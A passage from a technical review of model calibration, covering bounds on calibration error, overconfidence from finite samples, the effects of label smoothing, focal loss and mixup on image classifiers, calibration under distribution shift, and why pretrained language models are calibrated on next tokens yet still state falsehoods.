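Neither claim is a theorem, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither always holds. The logistic regression in the previous section is a counterexample to the first, since it remains miscalibrated even on unlimited training data. The measurements also depend on bins, because if no two training images get the same forecast, the ECE without bins is the average of $|y-f|$, which is far from zero for a network that still makes mistakes. The gap also sets only an upper limit on the ECE. If the 110-layer ResNet had fitted its training images perfectly, its test error would have allowed an ECE of about 28%, but the measured value was 16.5%.

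### Bounds for finite training sets

Two papers from 2025 prove inequalities of this kind, using smooth calibration error in place of binned ECE. For squared-loss training with the penalty $\lambda$ on the model's squared norm, Fujisawa and Futami extend their bound from the training data to new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{\lambda + \mathrm{err}} \;+\; 6\,\mathfrak{R}_n \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

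Here $\mathrm{err}$ is how far the penalized loss was above its minimum when the optimizer stopped. The first term limits the calibration error on the training data, and the other two limit the generalization gap. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family of models, which measures how closely some model in the family can match random plus and minus signs attached to $n$ inputs, so it is high when the family can fit pure noise.

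The closure condition still applies, so among the kernels discussed earlier the bound covers only the Laplace kernel with a single input. The others fail the condition because their functions are too smooth to include gradual corrections, which can have sharp bends. The single-input case is of some practical interest because a correction fitted to a network's logit after training has only one input. Fujisawa and Futami fitted kernel corrections to the outputs of small networks on two image collections. The smooth calibration error fell as the number of examples grew, and it generally rose when $\lambda$ was too large.

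A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ weakens the guarantee on the training data but shrinks the set of models that training can choose from. For a kernel whose values never exceed 1, the complexity term becomes $30/\sqrt{n\lambda}$. With the best $\lambda$ and exact minimization, guaranteeing a smooth calibration error of 0.1 takes about 140 million training examples. Under the weaker bound for kernels that fail the closure condition, it takes about 2.7 billion. These numbers reflect the proof more than kernel methods themselves, which need far less data in practice.

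Futami and Nitanda analyze the training term differently, using the functional gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the model's output on each training example. For log loss with logits as the output, each slope is $f - y$, the forecast minus the outcome. The calibration error on the training data is therefore the most that an allowed stake can earn from the negatives of these slopes. If the slopes are small, or if no gradual function of the logit correlates with them, the model is calibrated on its training data.

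Boosting suits this analysis because each round adds a function chosen to point against the functional gradient. The number of training examples needed for a smooth calibration error of $\varepsilon$ on new data grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for boosted trees, if the trees are deep enough, and as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for boosting with kernels. The kernel proof also assumes that some function in the family separates the two labels with a margin.

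The number of training steps has a role similar to that of $\lambda$ in Fujisawa and Futami's work. More steps of kernel boosting lower the bound on training calibration error but enlarge the set of functions the model could reach, which loosens the bound on the gap. Similarly, the ResNets were best calibrated on new images at some point before the end of training.

Their result for neural networks with one wide hidden layer, described in the previous section, rests on the same argument, because gradient descent on such a layer behaves much like boosting with a particular kernel.

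These guarantees don't cover the deep networks that Guo and colleagues measured. They apply to problems with two labels, and the neural network in the proof has a single hidden layer, with output weights that stay fixed during training. Nobody has shown that a deep network trained in the usual way satisfies the closure condition or ends near the lowest penalized loss. The most serious obstacle is the complexity term. If a family of networks can fit any labeling of the training images, its Rademacher complexity is 1/2, and the middle term of Fujisawa and Futami's bound is 3. Smooth calibration error never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information about these networks. A useful bound would have to depend on which of the many possible networks training produces.

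### Overconfidence without memorization

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, showed that overconfidence also appears where a model cannot memorize its training labels. The usual explanation is that networks with more weights than training examples can memorize every label. The paper studied logistic regression under ideal conditions. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the true probability of label 1 is the sigmoid of a weighted sum, $w_\star \cdot x$. The number of training examples $n$ is much larger than $d$. There is no penalty on the weights, and the optimizer finds the exact minimum of the loss.

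With unlimited data this model would recover $w_\star$ and be perfectly calibrated, unlike the logistic regression in the previous section, which failed because no setting of its weights gave the true probabilities. Bai and colleagues prove that with finite data, when $n$ and $d$ are both large, the model is overconfident at every level. Among cases with a forecast $p$ above 50%, the event happens less often than $p$, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

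The reason is visible in a formula for the actual frequency. Let $\hat w$ be the fitted weights, $\theta$ the angle between them and $w_\star$, and $z_p$ the logit of the forecast $p$. The frequency of the event is

$$E_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|\cos\theta}{\|\hat w\|}\; z_p \;+\; \|w_\star\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the double bars mean length, and $Z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve. If the fitted weights are exactly right, the fraction is 1, the second term vanishes, and the result is $p$. In practice $\hat w$ tends to be too long and to point in a slightly wrong direction. Both errors make the fraction smaller than 1, so the true logit is on average closer to zero than the fitted one. The random term lowers the frequency a little further, because the sigmoid flattens out at high logits.

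With 100 inputs, 10,000 training examples and true weights of length 1, the fitted weights are typically about 3% too long and point about 12 degrees away from the true ones. Events forecast at 90% then happen about 89% of the time. The expected log loss is about 0.005 above its minimum, and the earlier theorem allows a smooth calibration error of up to 0.05 at that excess. The actual errors are much smaller, but they are all toward overconfidence.

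Li and Sur (2025) used this analysis to correct the forecasts in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*. They estimate the angle between the fitted and true weights from the training data, then mix the fitted logit with random noise, using more noise when the angle is larger. If the weights were at right angles, the corrected forecast would equal the base rate for every input. They prove that the corrected forecasts approach perfect calibration as $n$ and $d$ grow together.

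Bai and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 100 inputs and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Logistic regression was overconfident in all of them, and more so with fewer examples. They also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers, from five CIFAR-10 categories. The model was overconfident on the true labels, but this could have happened because a linear model was wrong for photographs. To rule that out, they drew artificial labels from the fitted model's own probabilities and trained a new model on them. The new model had exactly the right form for these labels and was even more overconfident.

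Overconfidence has exceptions. Bai and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a specially built curve, adjusted the loss to match, and found a model that is underconfident, but only for forecasts between 50% and 51%. Their proof of overconfidence also requires the number of inputs $d$ to grow with the amount of data $n$. If $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, overconfidence and underconfidence become equally likely.

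This result shows that overconfidence doesn't require memorization, but it is consistent with the account based on generalization gaps. The model would be calibrated if it were fitted to the whole population, and it becomes overconfident only because it fits the quirks of a finite sample. This is a mild form of overfitting that occurs even when the examples far outnumber the weights. Bai and colleagues report that penalizing the weights generally helps here too, though the best penalty strength for calibration may differ from the best for accuracy.

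### When more parameters help

In Bai and colleagues' model, the number of weights equals the number of inputs, so varying $d/n$ can't separate the effect of a larger model from that of a harder problem. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* by analyzing networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, in which training adjusts only the last layer. They could then add hidden units while keeping the inputs and the amount of data the same.

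Their results resemble double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as models get larger. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit all its training labels. Overconfidence also peaked there when the weights were barely penalized. At the threshold, forecasts of 75% came true only half the time, so the model's confidence carried no information. Beyond the threshold, adding hidden units made the model less overconfident.

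A well-chosen penalty removes the peak in the test error, but whether it also fixes calibration depends on what the developer tunes it for. When Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the fewest mistakes, the model was still overconfident, with a peak in overconfidence near the threshold. Choosing the penalty with the lowest log loss on new data instead made calibration much better but led to slightly more mistakes. This agrees with the weight decay experiment on the 110-layer ResNet, where the best setting for accuracy was too weak for calibration.

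The decline beyond the threshold seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that deeper and wider ResNets were worse calibrated. The settings differ in too many ways to say which difference is responsible. The random-feature networks have bell-curve inputs and never learn features, while a ResNet adjusts every layer. It is also unclear how much double descent matters outside theory. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the effect is not expected when ordinary safeguards such as early stopping are used, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Still, the random-feature analysis shows that a larger network need not be more overconfident on the same data, and many later image classifiers, some of them larger than the ResNets of 2017, were better calibrated.

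## How altered training targets make classifiers underconfident

Developers of many recent image classifiers no longer train them on log loss with the true labels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) lists the training recipes of six widely used convolutional networks, and all six include label smoothing, which makes every label slightly uncertain, and mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels. Both can reduce overfitting, but they also change which forecast has the lowest expected loss, so that it is generally no longer the true probability.

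### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives the correct label a target probability of 1 and every other label a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a share $a$ of the correct label's target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels, including the correct one. The correct label's target becomes $1-a+a/K$, and every other label's becomes $a/K$. Training then minimizes log loss against these targets. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) traces label smoothing to a network called Inception-v2.

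Suppose that label $k$ has the true probability $p_k$ for some input. Averaged over the labels that might occur, its target is

$$q_k = (1-a)\,p_k + \frac{a}{K}.$$

The expected loss is $-\sum_k q_k \ln f_k$, which is the ordinary log loss for labels that occur with probabilities $q_k$. Log loss is strictly proper, so it is minimized when $f_k = q_k$. With $a = 0.1$ and 1,000 labels, an answer that is certain to be right gets a forecast of 90.01%, and an answer with a true probability of 70% gets 63.01%. The labels keep their order, so the top answer is unchanged, but its confidence is too low unless all labels are equally likely.

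The theorem that links calibration to the loss still holds for the smoothed labels, so if no simple correction would lower the smoothed loss, the network is close to calibrated against those labels. It is miscalibrated against the true labels, because a label forecast with probability $v$ occurs about a fraction $(v - a/K)/(1-a)$ of the time.

Smoothing also stops the unbounded logit growth described in the previous section. With ten labels and $a = 0.1$, training raises the correct label's logit when that label's predicted probability is below the 91% target and lowers it when the probability is above the target, as *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) explains. With 1,000 labels, the loss is lowest when the correct label's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)$, or about 9.1.

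Smoothing can therefore improve the calibration of a network that overfitting would otherwise make overconfident. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), smoothing with $a = 0.1$ lowered an image classifier's ECE to 0.035. It also improved the calibration of a translation model but made its log loss worse. One likely reason is that a smoothed model can't be fully confident about easy words. A forecast of 90% for a word that is certain to come next adds 0.105 nats to the log loss each time, while a forecast of 100% would add nothing.

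### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the true labels but changes the penalty. If the network gives the correct label the probability $f_y$, the loss is

$$-(1-f_y)^\gamma \ln f_y,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number that the developer chooses. At $\gamma = 0$ this is log loss. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. With $\gamma = 3$, an example with $f_y = 0.9$ counts for only a thousandth of its log loss.

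Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any $\gamma$ above zero. For a yes-or-no event with true probability $q$, the expected loss of the forecast $v$ is

$$-q(1-v)^\gamma \ln v - (1-q)\,v^\gamma \ln(1-v).$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$q\,\frac{\varphi(v)}{v} = (1-q)\,\frac{\varphi(1-v)}{1-v}, \qquad \varphi(v) = (1-v)^\gamma - \gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\ln v.$$

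When $\gamma = 0$, $\varphi$ is always 1 and the solution is $v = q$. For other values of $\gamma$, one can solve the equation numerically. The table compares the best forecasts for a yes-or-no question.

| True probability | Log loss | Label smoothing, $a=0.1$ | Focal loss, $\gamma=1$ | Focal loss, $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 62% | 56% |
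| 90% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 65% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 93% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ greatly lowers the forecast for answers that are likely but not certain. With two labels, the forecast that minimizes the expected loss is underconfident unless the true probability of the likelier label is 50% or 100%. With many labels, it can also be overconfident, but only when its highest probability is below 50%.

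Mukhoti and colleagues got better calibrated networks from focal loss, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest this is because its underconfidence can cancel the overconfidence caused by overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the $\gamma$ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. It rose to 3 when they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the images. One would expect more overfitting in deeper networks and with less training data. On most of 30 other datasets, log loss did better than focal loss.

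Solving the equation above for $q$ instead of $v$ converts a focal-loss forecast back into a true probability, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues give a version for any number of labels. The conversion has no parameters to tune and never changes which label is most probable. It greatly lowered the ECE of networks trained to read house numbers. On CIFAR-10 it raised the ECE, because training had not reached the forecasts that minimize the expected focal loss. The networks had overfitted, and the conversion removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the resulting overconfidence.

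### Mixup

*mixup* (2017) introduced a way to make new training examples by blending pairs of old ones:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A picture that is 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets a target of 70% cat and 30% dog. A setting $\alpha$ controls how even the blends tend to be.

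Mixup's effect on ordinary photographs is harder to derive than label smoothing's. A network that recognized the exact proportions of every blend would match every target and still be certain about an unblended photograph of a cat. Mixup can make a network underconfident on unblended photographs only to the extent that the network can't tell them from blended ones.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved that mixup is equivalent to moving every input and label part of the way toward the training set's average, then adding random noise that averages zero. Each input and label keeps a fraction of its original value equal to the dominant photograph's average share of a blend. That share is about 90% for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 77% for $\alpha = 0.8$, the two settings in the six recipes. If all labels are equally common, moving the labels this way is therefore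 label smoothing with $a$ of about 0.10 or 0.23. But mixup also shrinks the inputs toward their average, while users give the finished network unshrunk photographs. Carratino and colleagues recommend shrinking those photographs in the same way, which improved both accuracy and calibration in their experiments.

Experiments with mixup resemble those with focal loss. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that mixup made networks much better calibrated on several image collections, especially at high confidence. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) that it helps in certain statistical models with many inputs, and helps more as the model's capacity grows. But mixup can also make networks too underconfident. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that averaging the forecasts of several mixup-trained networks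 consistently made calibration worse, because averaging added to this underconfidence.

### The well-calibrated classifiers of 2021

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the most accurate were no longer badly overconfident. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, were among the most accurate and best calibrated. Two vision transformers of different sizes, with ImageNet error rates of 19.4% and 11.8%, had ECEs of 0.010 and 0.017, compared with 0.055 for the 152-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017.

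Larger networks within a family were usually slightly worse calibrated but clearly more accurate. To weigh these differences, Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets for a user who can refer low-confidence cases to a human at a fixed cost. The larger network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while its ECE was 0.009 higher. It had the lower overall cost at all practical referral rates.

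They also tested whether more data explained the improvement. They compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. (The paper calls this a 300-fold increase, but it is closer to 230-fold.) Accuracy rose with the amount of data, but calibration did not consistently improve. After temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, the ECEs of a 50-layer ResNet were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. When they kept the number of training steps fixed in another test, the number of images again had no significant effect.

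The result from Minderer and colleagues seems to conflict with the experiments of Carrell and colleagues, in which a constant supply of new images kept a network calibrated. The two findings may be compatible, because Minderer and colleagues added images only in the first stage of training. All the ResNets were then fine-tuned on the same ImageNet photographs, and could have overfitted those to a similar degree. Still, the result from Minderer and colleagues shows that developers can't count on a larger pretraining dataset to improve calibration.

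Minderer and colleagues suspected that network design, particularly the absence of convolutions, mattered most for calibration. Results from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), soon weakened that idea. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found that the most accurate ConvNeXt was better calibrated on ImageNet than the most accurate transformer, and that neither type was consistently better calibrated on other images.

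### Underconfidence on ImageNet

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite of the overconfidence reported in 2017. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt and two newer transformers, BEiT and EVA, were more accurate than three older networks but had higher ECEs, because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. (This ECE is higher than the figures from 2021, but the two studies used different versions of the network and different bins.) A single fitted temperature lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so most of its calibration error was a general lack of confidence.

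Hekler and colleagues then used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, all six networks made more mistakes. The older networks' ECE rose, as earlier studies had found, but the newer networks' ECE fell. The same happened with ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs gathered with ImageNet's original procedure. The newer networks' ECEs were 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, and the older networks' were 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

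The newer networks' ECE fell because their confidence was too low on clean images, and corruption lowered their accuracy toward it. The drop doesn't mean that they identified the corrupted images as difficult. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family and warned that such networks are not better calibrated in general, only "biased towards a high level of distribution shift". Correcting the confidence on clean images removes the advantage. With a temperature fitted to clean images, EVA's ECE at the two most severe levels of corruption was 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction.

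The results were different for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin-lesion photographs and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. On corrupted skin photographs, the ECE rose along with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The design alone therefore can't account for the falling ECE on ImageNet-C. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to training, especially pretraining on large numbers of similar images.

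### How much of this comes from the targets

Minderer and colleagues trained copies of EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing and found that more smoothing lowered confidence. ResNets behaved similarly. Before temperature scaling, the smoothed copies had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After each copy's temperature was fitted to clean images, the copy without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity, so smoothing had shifted the confidence without otherwise improving calibration. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident model family in the study and the only one whose developers had used label smoothing.

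The evidence that altered targets made ConvNeXt underconfident is circumstantial but fairly strong. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) gives ConvNeXt's original recipe, which uses mixup and label smoothing in the main training and keeps label smoothing of 0.1 during fine-tuning. If a network is right 86.2% of the time and its forecasts exactly minimize the smoothed loss, its average confidence is $0.9 \times 86.2\%$, or about 78%, and its ECE is 0.086, close to the measured 0.094. The match could be partly a coincidence, since overfitting would raise confidence and the earlier mixup might lower it.

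No such experiment exists for the ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA networks that Hekler and colleagues measured. They say that their study describes the underconfidence without investigating its causes, and that design, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization could all contribute. Separating the effects of these factors would require retraining large networks many times, changing one factor at a time.

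### Why shift makes networks overconfident

Minderer and colleagues found that most networks became more overconfident as images moved further from the training data. An example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question about each image by measuring a single number $s$. The two answers are equally common, and $s$ is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The correct logit is then $2s$, and a network that computes it is right 84% of the time, with an average confidence of 84%.

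Now suppose that blur doubles the variance of the noise, and accuracy falls to 76%. The same measurement is now weaker evidence, so the correct logit is only $s$. But the network still computes $2s$, because it was trained only on data with the original noise. The extra noise also produces more extreme values of $s$, so the network's average confidence rises slightly, to 86%, which makes it 10 points overconfident.

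If the developer had used label smoothing with $a = 0.1$, the average confidence would be 81% on clear images, which is 3 points too low, and 82% on blurred ones, which is 6 points too high. At some intermediate amount of blur, average confidence would equal accuracy, which is how a network's ECE can fall as its images get worse.

Shift can also make the network underconfident. This would happen if the new images were clearer than the training images, because the correct logit would then be larger than $2s$. Networks are usually overconfident in these tests because the new images are mostly harder.

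### Why calibration does not carry over

Calibration can fail on new data even if every input keeps its true probability, because the mix of inputs can change. In the earlier example, a 70% forecast is calibrated for an even mixture of inputs with true probabilities of 90% and 50%. If the 50% inputs become three times as common as the 90% inputs, the event happens in only 60% of the cases with this forecast.

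The perfect forecaster $f^*$ would pass this test, but other calibrated forecasters are generally calibrated only because their errors cancel within each group. A small post-processing gap has the same limitation, because its definition averages the expected loss over one distribution. If the true probabilities change, for example when a disease becomes more common among patients with the same symptoms, even the old $f^*$ is wrong.

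Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested changes of this kind that occur in practice, such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Without later correction, the networks trained with both label smoothing and a reward for spread-out forecasts were the best calibrated on shifted data, and neither method was as reliable alone. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of plain log loss.

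The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar images, as one would expect if these methods mainly lower confidence. Once Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the forecasts after training, no altered loss consistently beat log loss. Fine-tuning a large pretrained network helped whichever correction they used, and they attributed this to the pretraining rather than the network's size, based on an additional comparison. This result is compatible with the finding of Minderer and colleagues, who varied the amount of pretraining but did not test networks without it.

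Results from 2026 are mixed too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, temperature scaling raised one network's ECE by 0.058 at the most severe level of corruption and lowered another's by 0.057. The new training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) gave a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption on two sets of small photographs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the earlier studies it reviews changed only the inputs, not the distribution of labels that people give to the same images.

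## Why pretrained language models are calibrated on the next token

The miscalibrated image classifiers had either overfitted a small training set or learned from altered targets. Pretraining a language model usually avoids both problems, because it uses plain log loss on unaltered text, and there is so much text that the model trains on most of it about once. The resulting base models are often fairly well calibrated when they answer a question with a single token.

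### One pass through the text

A passage of 1,000 tokens supplies almost 1,000 next-token classification problems. In each one, the possible labels are the whole vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied models trained on 850 billion tokens. By comparison, CIFAR-100, on which the 110-layer ResNet became so overconfident, has 50,000 training photographs.

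If training makes only one pass through the text, the model predicts each token before learning from it, so its training loss is a fair estimate of its loss on new text. A correction that would lower one would also lower the other. This matters because calibration is equivalent to a small post-processing gap on new data, not on training data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer networks avoid the overconfidence of earlier image classifiers because, with massive datasets, lowering the training loss effectively lowers the test loss too.

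Training on the same text repeatedly weakens this argument. Suppose "Tuesday" comes next in 20% of the documents that contain a certain kind of sentence. On the first pass, a forecast of 20% has the lowest expected loss. By the tenth pass, a large model may have memorized which documents have "Tuesday" next, and it can lower its training loss by forecasting nearly 100% in those and nearly 0% in the others. If some of this certainty carries over to similar sentences in new documents, the model is overconfident there.

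Repeating the training data a few times may do little harm to calibration. In the experiment by Carrell and colleagues, the network trained for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images was well calibrated at first and became overconfident only later. Some texts, such as software licenses and famous poems, occur many times even in a single pass over the training data. Near-certainty about their next words is justified, because the same words will follow in new text.

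A single pass over the training data doesn't guarantee that the model has made every simple correction, so this is still an assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the assumption must also hold for each set of test questions separately. A model could be calibrated on average over the whole web and still be miscalibrated on trivia questions, which make up very little of it. They think this stronger assumption is plausible if the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text.

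### Evidence from single-token answers

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) is an early study often cited for next-token calibration, but it measured the predictions of fine-tuned classifiers rather than next-token predictions. Desai and Durrett took BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that learn by filling in hidden words, and fine-tuned each on three classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The ECE was between 1.8% and 2.7% on test data like the training data, and between 3.6% and 12.6% on data from other sources.

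Two older networks without pretraining had ECEs of 20% and 40% on the hardest of those other datasets, compared with about 12% for BERT and RoBERTa. But on one familiar dataset, the simpler of these two networks had the lowest ECE of any model, 1.0%. Label smoothing raised the pretrained models' ECE on familiar data to between 6% and 10%, as expected from a loss that rewards underconfidence.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested next-token forecasts directly in four models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights. Each prompt showed a question with lettered options and ended with "Answer:", and the forecast was the probability the model gave each letter. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and from four other tests, including MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. The largest models were well calibrated on all of them. Calibration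 nearly always improved with size, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration showed no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, so the models weren't calibrated simply because they were nearly always right.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help. Simply raising the probability of that option's letter would have helped, which seems to contradict the idea that training leaves no easy improvements. Training may have left this error because such questions are rare in ordinary text, so correcting it would hardly lower the training loss.

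They also turned each question into true-or-false questions about proposed answers. The largest model was well calibrated on these, except that its most extreme forecasts were overconfident. It had more difficulty judging answers it had written itself. Without examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "True" was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, but with examples it became reasonably accurate.

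Results for recent base models are similar but less clear-cut. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six of these models on MMLU, obtaining a probability for each answer option in three ways: from its letter, from the token "true" when the prompt asked whether that option was correct, and from a percentage the model wrote out.

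| Base model | Accuracy | ECE of letters | ECE of "true" | ECE of written percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 63% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 68% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.52 |

The probabilities the models gave the answer letters were off by 4 to 10 percentage points on average. These figures cover all four options, which makes them look better than an ECE for the top answer alone. Suppose a model always gives its top answer 80% and splits the rest evenly, but is right only 70% of the time. Its top answer is off by 10 points and each of the others by 3.3, so the average over all four is 5. The larger model was slightly better calibrated in the Llama and Qwen families but clearly worse in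 the Gemma family, so the trend with size that Kadavath and colleagues found isn't universal.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found much higher ECEs for letters on harder questions (arithmetic problems and graduate-level science) than on MMLU. In preliminary tests, some base models often had none of the four letters among their 20 most likely next tokens, so Müller and colleagues had to leave out the 27-billion-weight Gemma. Even when the letters get some probability, researchers usually rescale the four numbers to sum to 1, so the forecast they score isn't quite the one the model was trained to make.

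Evidence on the calibration of the largest commercial models is scarce. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the developers' reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none of the reports gave a calibration figure.

### The gain from rescaling

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models should be calibrated in at least a weak sense. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings, such as sentences or documents. Let $A$ be the set of strings whose probability under the model is above some threshold. The model gives these strings total probability $\hat p(A)$, and they make up a share $p(A)$ of the text it is learning to predict.

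Now multiply the probability of every string in $A$ by a number $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The expected log loss changes by

$$-\,p(A)\ln s + \ln\!\big(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big).$$

At $s = 1$, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. Kalai and colleagues call its absolute value $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so the model could still be improved easily. For example, if the model gives the strings in $A$ a total probability of 60% but they make up only 50% of the text, rescaling with $s = 2/3$ lowers the loss by 0.020 nats per string. Kalai and colleagues conclude that $\delta$ should be small for any family of models that can approximate such a rescaling.

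This argument applies the reasoning behind the equivalence theorem to a single correction, so the resulting notion of calibration is weak. It compares only two totals at one threshold. If one string in $A$ makes up 40% of the text and another 10%, a model that swaps the two probabilities still has $\delta = 0$. So does a model that has learned nothing about language and gives every string the same probability, because none of its probabilities is high enough to put a string in $A$. For weather forecasts, a similar condition would require only that, on days when the forecast is above a certain value, the average forecast match the frequency of rain.

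### Why a calibrated base model states falsehoods

Even this weak condition is enough to imply that base models make errors. Suppose that the training text contains no falsehoods. Let $V$ be the set of valid strings and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones, and set the threshold at $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of strings in $E$. Now imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones picked evenly from $E$. One can use the language model to take this test by labeling a statement valid whenever its probability is above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

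$$\text{rate of false output} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The bound comes from adding up the two kinds of mistakes on the test. Each false statement that passes as valid has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates these statements at least as often as the test picks them. The valid statements that fail make up a share $1-p(A)$ of the valid half. This share is at most $1-\hat p(A)+\delta$, where $1-\hat p(A)$ is how often the model generates a string outside $A$. Such a string is either false or one of at most $|V|$ valid strings, each with probability at most $1/|E|$.

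Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms in the theorem lower this minimum by about 2 percentage points, and $\delta$ lowers it further. Birthdays that appear once matter because their share can be used to estimate how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday never appeared. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

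A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated, because the training text usually gives a date. A calibrated model gives a date about as often as the text does. For an unfamiliar person, it might spread its probability evenly over the year, which is a reasonable forecast, but the reader sees only the one date it samples.

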